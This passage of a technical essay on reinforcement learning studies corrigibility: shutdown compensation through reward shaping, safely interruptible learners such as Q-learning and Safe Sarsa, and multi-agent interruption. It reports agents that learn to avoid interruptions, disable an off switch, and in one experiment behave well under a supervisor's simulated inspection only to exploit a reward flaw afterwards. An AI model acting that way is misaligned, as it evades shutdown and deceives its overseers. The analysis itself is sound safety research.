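Shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s₁), from the values of both actions. If Φ(s₁) = 2, for instance, they become −0.2 and −0.3. Action b stays ahead by 0.1 under every potential, so a designer who shapes the interrupted task correctly also preserves the avoidance.

The 1999 theorem compares two versions of a task with different rewards but the same transition probabilities. Interruptions change those probabilities, so the interrupted and uninterrupted tasks are different MDPs. Compensation must make the optimal policies of the uninterrupted task optimal in the interrupted one. If the two tasks have different optimal policies before compensation, any added reward that succeeds must change which policies are optimal in the interrupted task, and so violate policy invariance there.

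*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* states that shaping in episodic tasks is policy-invariant only if the expected shaping term left over at the end of the episode does not depend on the agent's current action. Compensation violates this condition by design, because it must be larger when an action leads to an interruption that loses the agent more reward.

### The boundary term as compensation

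The boundary term that shaping leaves when an episode stops early depends on the agent's actions in just this way. The argument below combines Grześ's identity for that term with Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward. The argument itself appears in neither paper.

Let V* be the optimal value function of the uninterrupted task, and use it as the potential. If an episode ends in s_N after N steps, then

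shaped return = return + γ^N V*(s_N) − V*(s₀).

At a natural ending, no reward remains to be earned, so V*(s_N) is zero and the zero rule holds automatically. At a shutdown partway through the task, V*(s_N) is generally not zero. Code that follows Grześ's rule would reset the potential to zero, which preserves the optimal policies of the interrupted task. If the designer instead applies the rule only at natural endings, a shutdown leaves a boundary term of γ^N V*(s_N). This is the value, discounted to the start of the episode, of a reward of V*(s_N) given at shutdown. It is also the corrective reward for a switch to a reward function that is zero everywhere. The term therefore compensates the agent exactly for the shutdown, whereas the term left by an arbitrary potential would distort the task.

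Bellman's equation confirms that the payment has the right size. In an ordinary task, the equation sets the value of a state equal to the highest expected sum, over all actions, of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Let p be the probability of a shutdown on arrival in s′, and let W be the unknown optimal value function of the interrupted task with the payment included. Then

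W(s) = max_a E[ r + γ( (1 − p) W(s′) + p V*(s′) ) ].

Now try W = V*. The inner bracket becomes (1 − p)V*(s′) + pV*(s′), which is V*(s′) for any p, and the equation turns into

V*(s) = max_a E[ r + γV*(s′) ].

This is Bellman's equation for the uninterrupted task, and V* satisfies it by definition. For bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation for W has only one bounded solution, so V* is the optimal value function of the compensated task. The value of each action also matches Q*, so the two tasks have the same optimal actions in every state. Since p has dropped out of the equation, it may differ between states and depend on the agent's actions. An optimal agent gains nothing by changing p, as indifference requires.

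For the learner, the payment has the same effect as treating the shutdown as a pause and bootstrapping with a correct value estimate.

Holtman's balancing term, which also subtracts the value of the new task, fits the same scheme. Shape the rewards with V*_old until the switch in s_N, and with V*_new afterwards. The steps before the switch leave γ^N V*_old(s_N) − V*_old(s₀). The endless run of steps after it leaves −γ^N V*_new(s_N), by the cancellation that proves the 1999 theorem. Apart from the constant for the starting state, the sum is

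γ^N [ V*_old(s_N) − V*_new(s_N) ],

which is the balancing term discounted to the start. The code has to score s_N twice to get this result: with the old potential for the step that arrives there, and with the new potential for the step that leaves. If it used the new potential for both steps, everything except the starting constant would cancel and the agent would receive no compensation.

### An exact match leaves ties

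For the robot choosing between a watched and an unwatched route, the watched route leads to a reward of 10, with a 10% chance of shutdown in state x. Suppose the robot could have continued from x to the same reward, so that V*(x) = 10. With the compensation, the watched route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, as it would be without interruptions, and the unwatched route is still worth 8. But going to x on purpose to be shut down is now also worth 10, so any larger compensation would make the robot prefer shutdown to everything else.

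The tie already exists in the uninterrupted task, where the robot can go to x first and then collect the 10. It is harmless there because the robot reaches the goal either way. In the interrupted task, a robot that breaks the tie in favour of x is shut down every time and never reaches the goal. Compensation makes the agent choose among the policies that are optimal without interruptions, and some of those may accomplish nothing when interruptions occur. A small penalty for the detour to x, or discounting if the detour takes longer, would break the tie in favour of the direct route.

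Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a related problem in which a person can shut down his agent only in a certain "button state", which the agent may be able to avoid. Suppose the designers compensate the agent with the reward it would expect to receive after reaching the button state. The agent then accepts the button if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it if doing so would bring a small gain, perhaps because it can reuse parts of the shutdown mechanism. Carey considers this compensation too brittle for that reason.

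The correspondence explains the result. If continuing from the button state is worth 10 and the way around is worth 10.1, the way around also has the higher Q* in the uninterrupted task, so an agent that behaves as it would without interruptions will take it. Preventing this would require compensation greater than V*. Carey considers compensation equal to the value of avoiding shutdown, here 10.1, and finds that it makes the agent exactly indifferent, so its choice is undefined. Letting a person decide whenever the agent is indifferent does not help, because the agent would be indifferent in every button state and would leave every decision there to the person.

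### Paying for a single forced action

An override needs a smaller payment than a shutdown because the agent keeps its future. Suppose the operator forces action f in state s. The agent could have expected V*(s) and now expects Q*(s, f), so the payment has to be

V*(s) − Q*(s, f) = −A*(s, f),

the negative of the advantage of the forced action. It is zero if the operator happens to force an optimal action, and positive otherwise.

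Bellman's equation again confirms the amount of compensation. Suppose an override occurs in s with probability θ, and let W = V*. With probability 1 − θ, the agent chooses for itself and gets V*(s). With probability θ, it gets Q*(s, f) plus the compensation, which add up to V*(s). The value of s in the compensated task is therefore V*(s) for every θ.

The compensation is simpler if the designer has already shaped the rewards with Φ = V*. The expected shaped reward of a forced step is then A*(s, f), and adding −A*(s, f) brings it to zero. Setting the shaped reward to zero on every forced step gives the same expected result without requiring the designer to know Q*(s, f), and it also removes the random variation between forced steps. The code must record who chose each action, because the agent must still bear the full loss when it chooses f itself.

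So there are three ways to write the compensation for an override: as a difference between two values, as a negative advantage, and as a shaped reward of zero. The last of these covers shutdown too. After a shutdown, every later shaped reward is zero because the episode has ended, and zero is also what an optimal agent would have received on average if it had carried on. In this accounting, a shutdown is an override that never ends. For either kind of interruption,

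expected compensated return = V*(s₀) + E[ sum of γ^t A*(s_t, a_t) over the steps the agent controls ].

No advantage is positive, so the agent can do no better than V*(s₀), and it reaches that value if it chooses an optimal action whenever it is in control.

When compensation is based on V*, an agent that makes mistakes is better off when somebody overrides it, because it loses reward only on the steps it controls. In the two-state task, an agent that mistakenly chooses b in s₂ one time in ten loses an average of 0.1 per visit when left alone and nothing when overridden. An agent that learns the value of its own imperfect behaviour could therefore learn to seek interruptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general definition of the corrective reward avoids this by using the value of the agent's own policy instead of V*, so an agent that makes mistakes receives only what it would have earned if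 left alone.

Real overrides often last longer than one step. In the model that Conrad and colleagues use for their drone, the supervisor hands back control with a certain probability that depends on the history and on how long the override has already lasted. Nobody needs to know the length in advance to compensate for such an override, since the payments can come step by step. If it starts in s₀ and ends in s_k, the payments for the forced steps add up, on average and after discounting, to

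V*(s₀) − E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V*(s_k) ].

The compensation is what the agent could have earned from the start, minus the sum of what it earned under the supervisor's control and what it can still earn afterwards. For example, a drone receives more compensation after a manoeuvre that leaves it in a bad position than after one that leaves it on course.

Armstrong and O'Rourke derive a closely related payment for Sarsa, the on-policy rule that learns from the next action actually taken. Suppose the agent's policy would have chosen a′ in the next state s′, but an interruption forces f. They add

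αγ [ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, f) ]

to the updated estimate, so that Sarsa learns as if the agent had taken a′. If the estimates are correct and a′ is the best action, the bracket equals V*(s′) − Q*(s′, f), the negative advantage again. The factor γ appears because the correction enters the update for the step before the forced action, and α appears because it goes directly into the estimate and not into the reward.

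### The two-state task with compensation

In the two-state task, the advantage of b in s₂ is −1, so the operator has to add a reward of 1 for each forced b. A forced step in s₂ then gives a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, the same as choosing a. The policy that always chooses a therefore receives 1 at every step and has a value of 2, however often the operator interrupts.

The table compares this with the uncompensated task, again with both actions in s₂ leading back to s₁.

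| Interruption rate θ in s₂ | Always a, no payment | Always a, with payment | b once, then a, with payment | Always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

With compensation, action a in s₁ has a value of 2 and action b has a value of 1.9 at every interruption rate, the same margin as in the uninterrupted task.

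Shaping with Φ = 2 turns the four rewards into advantages and gives the same ranking. Compensation changes the −1 for b in s₂ to 0 only when the operator forced the action. Always choosing a is then worth 0, choosing b once is worth −0.1, and always choosing b is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. Adding back the starting potential of 2 gives 2, 1.9 and 1.8.

The agent's choice in s₁ does not depend on getting the payment exactly right. If the operator pays c for each forced step, the policy that always chooses a is worth

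2 − (2/3) θ (1 − c).

This stays above 1.8 as long as θ(1 − c) is below 0.3. At θ = 0.5, c must exceed 0.4, and at θ = 1, when the agent never chooses in s₂, c must exceed 0.7. The compensation can be inexact because there is a gap of 0.1 between the two actions in s₁, and a smaller gap would allow less error.

The agent is indifferent to interruption only when c is exactly 1. At c = 0.9, it loses 0.1 at each interruption and would give up as much as 0.1 in reward to prevent one if it could. At c = 1.1, it gains 0.1 and would give up the same amount to cause one. Neither incentive affects the agent's behavior in the two-state task, because none of its actions change θ.

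## Learning rules that leave interruptions out

Exact compensation depends on values that the agent has not yet learned. Orseau and Armstrong instead leave the reward unchanged and rely on the learning rule.

### Interruption as a change of policy

If a rescue or forced stop is an event in the environment, the agent learns about it as it does any other part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, so the forced actions appear in the data as if the agent had chosen them.

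Their scheme has three parts. The initiation function I gives each state a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it calls for an interruption. It can respond to an operator's remote control, or to a detector that recognises when a robot is about to go over a cliff. A cap θ_t, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability of interruption at time t. The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the edge. If π is the base policy, which the agent follows when left alone, the interruptible agent takes action a in state s with probability

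θ_t I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a | s).

Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I belong to the agent, not its environment. These numbers give the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the stop button, not how often people press it.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares the value of the base policy with that of the best policy from time t onward, given the history the interrupted agent has produced so far and assuming no further interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which the gap between these two values shrinks to zero. In a weaker version, only the gap's average over time has to shrink to zero.

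The comparison starts from the state in which the interruptions have left the agent, so reward already lost to them doesn't count against it. The gap measures only whether the agent has learned the wrong lessons. In the two-state example, a policy that maximises return under interruption fails the test because the gap stays at 0.2 forever. A designer could easily pass the test by training the agent without interruptions and adding the stop mechanism afterwards, so the definition matters for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

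### Q-learning, Sarsa and one changed line

Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof covers finite MDPs with bounded rewards in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also requires that learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, that exploration fades to zero, and that the interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The reason is the target of the update, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). Given the state and the executed action, the reward and the next state have the same distribution whoever chose the action, and the maximum doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Interruptions therefore change how often the learner updates each entry of its table, but not the value that entry moves towards. In the two-state example, forced steps teach the learner that b in s₂ is worth 1. Its estimate for a in s₂ remains 2, so the maximum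 used to update s₁ is still 2.

Sarsa's target contains the next action that the agent executes, which may be a forced one. If the interruption policy always forces action f, Sarsa's estimates converge to the solution of

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ( θ I(s′) Q(s′, f) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ) ].

Sarsa's estimates take account of future interruptions, which the definition forbids. If both actions in s₂ lead back to s₁ and θ approaches 1, Sarsa's estimate for a in s₁ approaches 1.45. This is lower than its estimate of 1.8 for b, so the agent stays where nobody interrupts it.

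Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's repair, changes one line. When the update needs a next action, the learner draws a′ from its own base policy in s′, whatever action it then executes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′).

The target no longer depends on θ, and Safe Sarsa has the same guarantee as Q-learning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's payment for Sarsa leads to the same update, because it replaces the value of the forced action with that of a′.

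### Why the stop button must sometimes fail

If an interruption is certain in some state, the agent never tries its own actions there and can't learn their value. The cap θ_t must therefore stay below 1, but it should approach 1 because operators want the button to work.

Suppose the operator presses the button every time the agent visits a state with m actions. With probability ε, the agent's base policy explores by picking an action at random. An action that neither the interruption policy nor the current estimates favour then gets a try with probability ε(1 − θ)/m. On the n-th visit, Orseau and Armstrong set

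ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The probability of a try becomes cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which ensures infinitely many tries. If ε and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n, the probabilities would shrink like 1/n² and have a finite sum, so at some point the agent would try the action for the last time.

A sum can grow without limit but very slowly. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, the agent makes on average about five such tries in the first 10,000 visits and about seven in the first million. The theorem guarantees that the estimates eventually become correct, but under constant interruption a real machine may not last long enough to reach that point.

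Their other schedule uses the total time t instead of a count for each state, with ε_t = c/log t and θ_t = 1 − c′/log t. To reach a remote state and try an action there, the agent may need a long run of uninterrupted exploratory steps. The probability of such a run is a power of 1/log t, which shrinks more slowly than 1/t, so the sum again grows without limit. With c′ = 1, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps and 0.95 after a billion. The scheme decides separately at each step whether to interrupt, so after a million steps a long override would still lapse in about seven steps out of every hundred, which could be dangerous for a robot at the edge of a cliff.

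Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such slow rates account for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster rates may be enough in practice.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version of the property for an idealised agent that doesn't need a finite table, adapted from work by Lattimore and Hutter. The proof covers all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. The agent goes through a list of these environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its whole history, and occasionally explores at random for about log t steps. Starting these explorations with probability of order 1/√t, instead of the original 1/t, allows θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1).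 No computer could run this agent, but the result shows that even an ideal learner and planner can have the property.

### Paying the learner its own estimate

After a shutdown there is no next action, so the learner needs another way to value the state in which it stopped. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem for episodes that a time limit ends early, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend bootstrapping from the last state unless the task itself has ended, and consider this valid whenever something outside the task stops an episode early.

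Their rule can be compared with compensating a Q-learner that somebody shuts down on arrival in s′. A designer who can't supply V*(s′) could instead reward the learner with its current estimate of that value, max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

| Treatment of the shutdown | Target for Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| As a real ending | r |
| As a real ending, with the learner's own estimate as payment | r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) |
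| Ignored, with the usual bootstrapping | r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) |

The last two targets are identical, so two learners that start with the same table and have the same experiences will make the same changes and choose the same actions, by the induction Wiewiora used for shaping. For a tabular learner with bootstrapped updates, giving the learner its own estimate as a reward and ignoring the interruption are the same method.

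This explains how Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, could describe Orseau and Armstrong's approach as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected before the interruption, even though their learning rules add no compensating reward.

Common software already makes this adjustment at time limits. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, from the Stable-Baselines3 library of learning algorithms, checks whether a time limit cut the episode off. If so, it multiplies the learner's value estimate for the last state by γ and adds the result to the last reward.

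In one experiment, Pardo and colleagues trained a Q-learner on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, and a penalty of 1 per move. They stopped every episode after three steps. When the learner treated the time limit as a real ending, it learned to head for the nearer goal. When it bootstrapped at the limit, it learned to act as if the episode would continue, heading for the more valuable goal even from cells too far away to reach it in three steps.

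The learner has to distinguish between the ways an episode can end. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between learning programs and their environments, separates termination, which depends on the state reached, from truncation, which depends on time. A shutdown by an operator fits neither definition neatly, because it may well depend on the state but is not part of the task. It should count as truncation. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* marks code as incorrect if it uses a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation.

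The equality holds only if the program recalculates the compensating reward at every update. If it stores this reward with the experience and replays it later, it will use an outdated estimate, while a bootstrapping learner uses the current one. Both methods also need experience of what happens after s′ when nobody intervenes, so they depend on the shutdown button sometimes failing. If a shutdown follows every arrival in s′, the estimate for s′ never changes from its initial value. An initial value of zero gives the same target as a real end of the episode, and one that is far too high makes the agent seek shutdown.

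A designer should use only one of these methods. Bootstrapping after a shutdown and also adding a compensating reward counts the lost future twice. With overrides, the error is harder to notice. Q-learning needs no compensating reward for overrides, but suppose the designer of the two-state task adds 1 to the reward of each forced b in s₂. The learner credits the extra reward to action b, whose target becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as for a. If nearly all its experience of b comes from forced steps, it will be almost indifferent between the two actions when it chooses for itself.

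### Deleting interrupted experience

The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that deleting every interrupted episode from the training data can lead an agent to choose the worse action. In its example, action b leads to a state worth 1/2 and action a leads to a state s₁ worth 1/3, so the agent should choose b. From s₁ the agent moves by chance to s₃ or s₄, and it is interrupted whenever it enters s₃. After the interrupted episodes are deleted, the remaining data contain only moves from s₁ to s₄, so s₁ appears to be worth 2/3. The agent now prefers a, which also leads to more interruptions.

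Deletion can work if it removes single steps and if the interruption doesn't depend on how the step turned out. El Mhamdi and colleagues use deletion in systems where several agents learn at once. In their example, Adam's self-driving car travels ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their rewards, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Nobody has interrupted Bob's car, and a safely interruptible learning rule in each car would not help, because Adam's braking is part of the environment that Bob's car learns from.

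The original definition also fits multi-agent systems poorly, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and their joint learning may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which has two conditions. The agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often while θ rises to 1. The probabilities for the next estimates, given the current estimates, state and action, must also not depend on θ.

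Agents that observe one another's actions and keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions satisfy both conditions with Q-learning or a rule like Safe Sarsa. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, so ten agents with two actions each need 1,024 entries per state.

Independent learners, which keep estimates only for their own actions, fail to leave interruptions out even in a tiny game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1, and the second agent's own estimates also favour 1. When the first agent plays 0, it gets the reward only if the second is not interrupted, explores and picks 0, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2. At ε = 0.2, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% at θ = 0.9. The first agent's estimate for 0 therefore depends on how often the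 second is interrupted.

As a remedy, every agent receives a signal after each step showing whether any of them was interrupted, so that they can all skip the update if one was. In the remaining data, the first agent gets its reward in 10% of cases at every θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this pruning restores dynamic safe interruptibility. Their pruning avoids the bias seen in the earlier example because their interruptions replace actions before the outcome is known, so whether a step was interrupted gives no further information about its result once the state and the joint action are known. In the earlier example, the interruption depended on where the agent had ended up. Deleting only what the agent did in s₃, and keeping the move that took it there, would have avoided the bias.

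Even with pruning, interruptions can influence which of several stable outcomes the agents settle on, because they make some updates more frequent than others. The schedules for ε and 1 − θ must also shrink more slowly when there are more agents. For m agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues let both shrink like one over the m-th root of n, but the probability bound in their proof then falls like 1/n², which is too fast. Using the 2m-th root would repair the proof, and for a single agent it gives Orseau and Armstrong's square root. Under this slower schedule, with two agents and constants of 1, each agent would still ignore a tenth of its interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state.

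### Supervisors who inspect the policy

Real supervisors may react to what an agent would do in other states as well as to its present state. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* models such cases with the modified-action MDP, an ordinary MDP plus a function P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The paper calls π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. Because P_A can depend on all of π, the model covers a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation, as well as damaged motors and errors from compressing a neural network.

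The objective that an algorithm pursues determines how it responds:

- Q-learning converges to Q* of the unmodified MDP for every P_A, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state and action.
- Virtual Sarsa, whose update is that of Safe Sarsa, does the same.
- Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa, takes account of modifications at later steps but ignores them for the action it is choosing now. It avoids states where modifications would cost it reward. In some tasks it has no stable solution at all.
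- Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward take account of everything. They may steer away from supervised states, and they may also shape the policy itself to mislead the supervisor.

Leike and colleagues attributed their agents' different behaviour to whether they learned on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications, so this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour.

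One experiment shows how these responses differ. An agent chooses between a simulated and a real version of a task, and lands in the other version 10% of the time. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm had 100 training runs of ten million steps and reached the same policy in all of its runs. The last column of the table follows from these rewards.

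| Algorithm | Version chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and keeps the more successful ones, learned to behave well under inspection and exploit the flaw afterwards. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but the paper considers them arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. An agent that ignores interruptions keeps attempting what the supervisor stops, so ignoring them doesn't make it behave well.

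Ignoring interruptions isn't always desirable either. The paper repeated simplified versions of two of Leike and colleagues' grid tasks. In one, the agent can disable an off switch. In the other, it can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. (Some runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered over the switch, probably because of a fixed learning rate.) Orseau and Armstrong mention a similar case, a robot that people stop every night at two o'clock. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be stopped won't do so.

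The result can reverse depending on which action the programmer records. If the data contain the executed action, Q-learning ignores the modification. If they contain the action the agent chose before the override, the modification becomes part of how the environment responds to that choice, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. A designer can get both grid tasks right by recording executed actions for the off switch and chosen actions for the whisky. But a careless decision about which action to record could remove safe interruptibility from an algorithm that provably has it.

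Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safely interruptible. The 2021 paper tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with a modification that favoured actions the policy was unlikely to choose. Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst action, which the modification often replaced with the best, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two actions and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the modification nor exploited it, and the paper leaves a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

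### What the proofs leave outside the state

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the state includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. The claim about signals is too strong, because Orseau and Armstrong's initiation function depends on the state, which can therefore include a pressed button. El Mhamdi and colleagues explicitly let the agent observe whether the button is pressed. In the off-switch task, a Q-learning agent can see and reach the means of disabling the switch but still doesn't use it.

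The proofs assume that an interruption only replaces actions, and that no action can change the table of estimates or the update rule. Hudson is right that the state must also describe the agent if people interrupt it by changing its goal, or if it can edit its own code. Hudson therefore makes the agent's goal part of the state, so an interruption is an ordinary transition to a state with a different goal. Q-learning's maximum would leave out a forced action, but this transition has none, so the agent learns how much reward the interruption loses, as it would for any other transition.

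Yudkowsky objects that the learning rules change only what happens after an actual interruption, so they don't cover an agent that foresees its first interruption. He makes a related objection that an agent that understood its own code would have no reason to keep the part that makes it interruptible.

The first objection doesn't apply to a tabular Q-learner, which has no foresight beyond its table. For an agent that plans, whether it applies depends on what the agent's model takes as input. Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans far ahead, but every environment in its list responds to executed actions, so its plans never account for the possibility that something might replace the action it has chosen. An agent whose model predicts the results of its choices, overrides included, has the same problem as the Q-learner with the wrong log. It can use the model to work out how much reward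 it would lose to an interruption, and start avoiding interruptions before the first one happens.

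## Learning the compensation from experience

A shutdown in state s requires compensation of V*(s), and a forced action f requires V*(s) − Q*(s, f). These values are unknown when training starts, so the learner has to estimate them while people are interrupting it. The first compensation amounts will therefore be wrong, and the amount for the same interruption will change during training.

### Potentials that change during training

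The boundary term supplies the compensation when the potential is V*. An obvious plan is therefore to use the current estimate of V* as the potential and to update it as the estimate improves. Some researchers doubted that an agent could settle on a policy while its shaping rewards kept changing, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it can. If Φ_k is the potential at step k, they give a transition from s to s′ the shaping reward

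γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s).

This formula evaluates each state's potential when the agent arrives there and subtracts the same value when the agent leaves. The terms cancel along the trajectory as they do for a fixed potential, so shaping still shifts every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ₀(s₀).

Their experiment used potentials that never settled and contained no useful information. A Q-learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It received a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential for that state between 0 and 50. In a second version, it drew the potential between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which on average pulled the agent the wrong way. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agent learned the 41-step route with both kinds of shaping, though more slowly than without any.

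The potentials are easy to pair with the wrong times. Suppose there is no discounting, and a robot waits three steps in a state while the learner raises that state's potential from 4 to 6, 8 and 10. The robot then moves to the goal, where the potential is 0. With the correct pairing, the shaping rewards are 2, 2, 2 and −10, which add up to −4, the same as if the robot had gone to the goal at once. If the code uses the newest potential for both terms, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −10, so the total is 6 lower because the state's potential rose while the robot waited there.

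Devlin and Kudenko's proof adds up an endless trajectory, where no potential is left over. If the episode stops after N steps, the same sum gives

shaped return = return + γ^N Φ_N(s_N) − Φ₀(s₀).

Bahrpeyma therefore restates the theorem for tasks that end, adding the condition that the final potential must not depend on the preceding action. The final potential is usually set to zero. Compensation cannot meet this condition, whether the potential is fixed or changing, because the final potential is the compensation itself.

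The cancellation is still useful because every revision made during the episode drops out of the sum, so the compensation depends only on Φ_N(s_N), the estimate for the last state at the moment of shutdown. If that estimate equals V*(s_N), the agent receives the right compensation however bad the earlier estimates were.

The number's inputs also matter. A potential that follows a schedule fixed in advance causes no difficulty, since one can treat time as part of the state. The same is true of a potential that depends on a summary, such as a count of visits, if the summary's next value depends only on its present value and on what happens next. Bahrpeyma separates these cases from potentials built on the learner's own value estimates, its stored experience or its current policy. With potentials of that second kind, the shaped task is an MDP only if its state includes all of those things. A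 guarantee about that much larger process does not imply that the original task's optimal policies remain optimal.

An estimate of V* taken from the learner's table belongs to the last group. The agent's choices about what to explore change the table, and therefore the compensation it receives later. A designer can prevent this within each stretch of training by making the compensation a fixed function of the state and revising that function only between stretches. During each stretch, the agent then faces an ordinary MDP, although the compensation is somewhat wrong.

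### Time limits as a precedent

Learners have been estimating the value of unfinished episodes for years, because most training episodes stop at a time limit. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state as the expected reward up to the limit T plus the discounted value of the state reached there:

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(T−t−1) r_(T−1) + γ^(T−t) V(s_T) ].

The last term is the payment for a shutdown at s_T. The learner doesn't know V(s_T) either, so it uses its current estimate.

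Their grid with two goals shows how much is lost without this term. Episodes lasted three steps, so a learner that treated the limit as a real ending got no credit for the future on a third of its moves. For cells not next to a goal, its values settled at

V(s) = ⅔ [ −1 + γ max V(s′) ] + ⅓ (−1).

The same equation describes an agent that someone shuts down, without compensation, after one move in three. The value is 49 one step from the goal, which is worth 50. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 31.3 at two steps and 19.7 at three, whereas a learner that bootstraps at the limit learns values of 47.5 and 46.0 at those distances.

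The method also works for agents too complex for a table of values. Pardo and colleagues tested it with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses value estimates to train a neural-network policy. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, trained in episodes of at most 300 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Another agent had to push a cube to a series of targets. Its training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough for only one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps it reached far more targets than an agent trained without bootstrapping at the limit.

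A Hopper that could see how much time remained, and whose episode truly ended at the time limit, learned to dive forward in its last moments to gain distance. Nothing after the limit counted, so it had no reason to stay upright. An agent that can foresee an uncompensated shutdown has the same reason to ignore the condition it will be in afterwards.

Unlike its predecessor OpenAI Gym, the Gymnasium library clearly separates termination, where the task really ends, from truncation, where the episode is cut off. The paper *Gymnasium* illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the driver loses nothing by crashing just after the line. If it is a truncation, the driver learns to cross the line in a state from which it could keep racing, and so drives somewhat slower.

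Reporting a shutdown as a truncation gives the learner the right target. Overrides don't end the episode, so the truncation signal doesn't cover them. For each override, the code still has to record the executed action.

Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping needs reliable value estimates, and they tested it only with stops at a fixed time, which an agent cannot bring forward. An agent may well be able to bring a shutdown forward, and a wrong estimate could then give it a reason to do so.

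### A procedure for tabular learners

The following procedure combines bootstrapping at a cut-off with the compensation derived earlier. It keeps one table of estimates, Q̂, for the uninterrupted task. V̂(s) is the highest entry for state s.

1. Start Q̂ at any values and let the agent act.
2. After each step, record the state s, the action a that was executed, the reward r and the next state s′. Also record whether the operator forced the action, whether the task ended naturally, and whether somebody shut the agent down.
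3. If the task ended naturally, set the target to r. In every other case, including a shutdown, set it to r + γV̂(s′).
4. Move Q̂(s, a) a small step towards the target.
5. After an interruption, work out the payment from the current table. A shutdown on arrival in s′ adds γV̂(s′) to the last reward. A forced action f in state s adds V̂(s) − Q̂(s, f) to the reward for that step.
6. Give the payment to the agent that needs it, and leave it out of the target in step 3.

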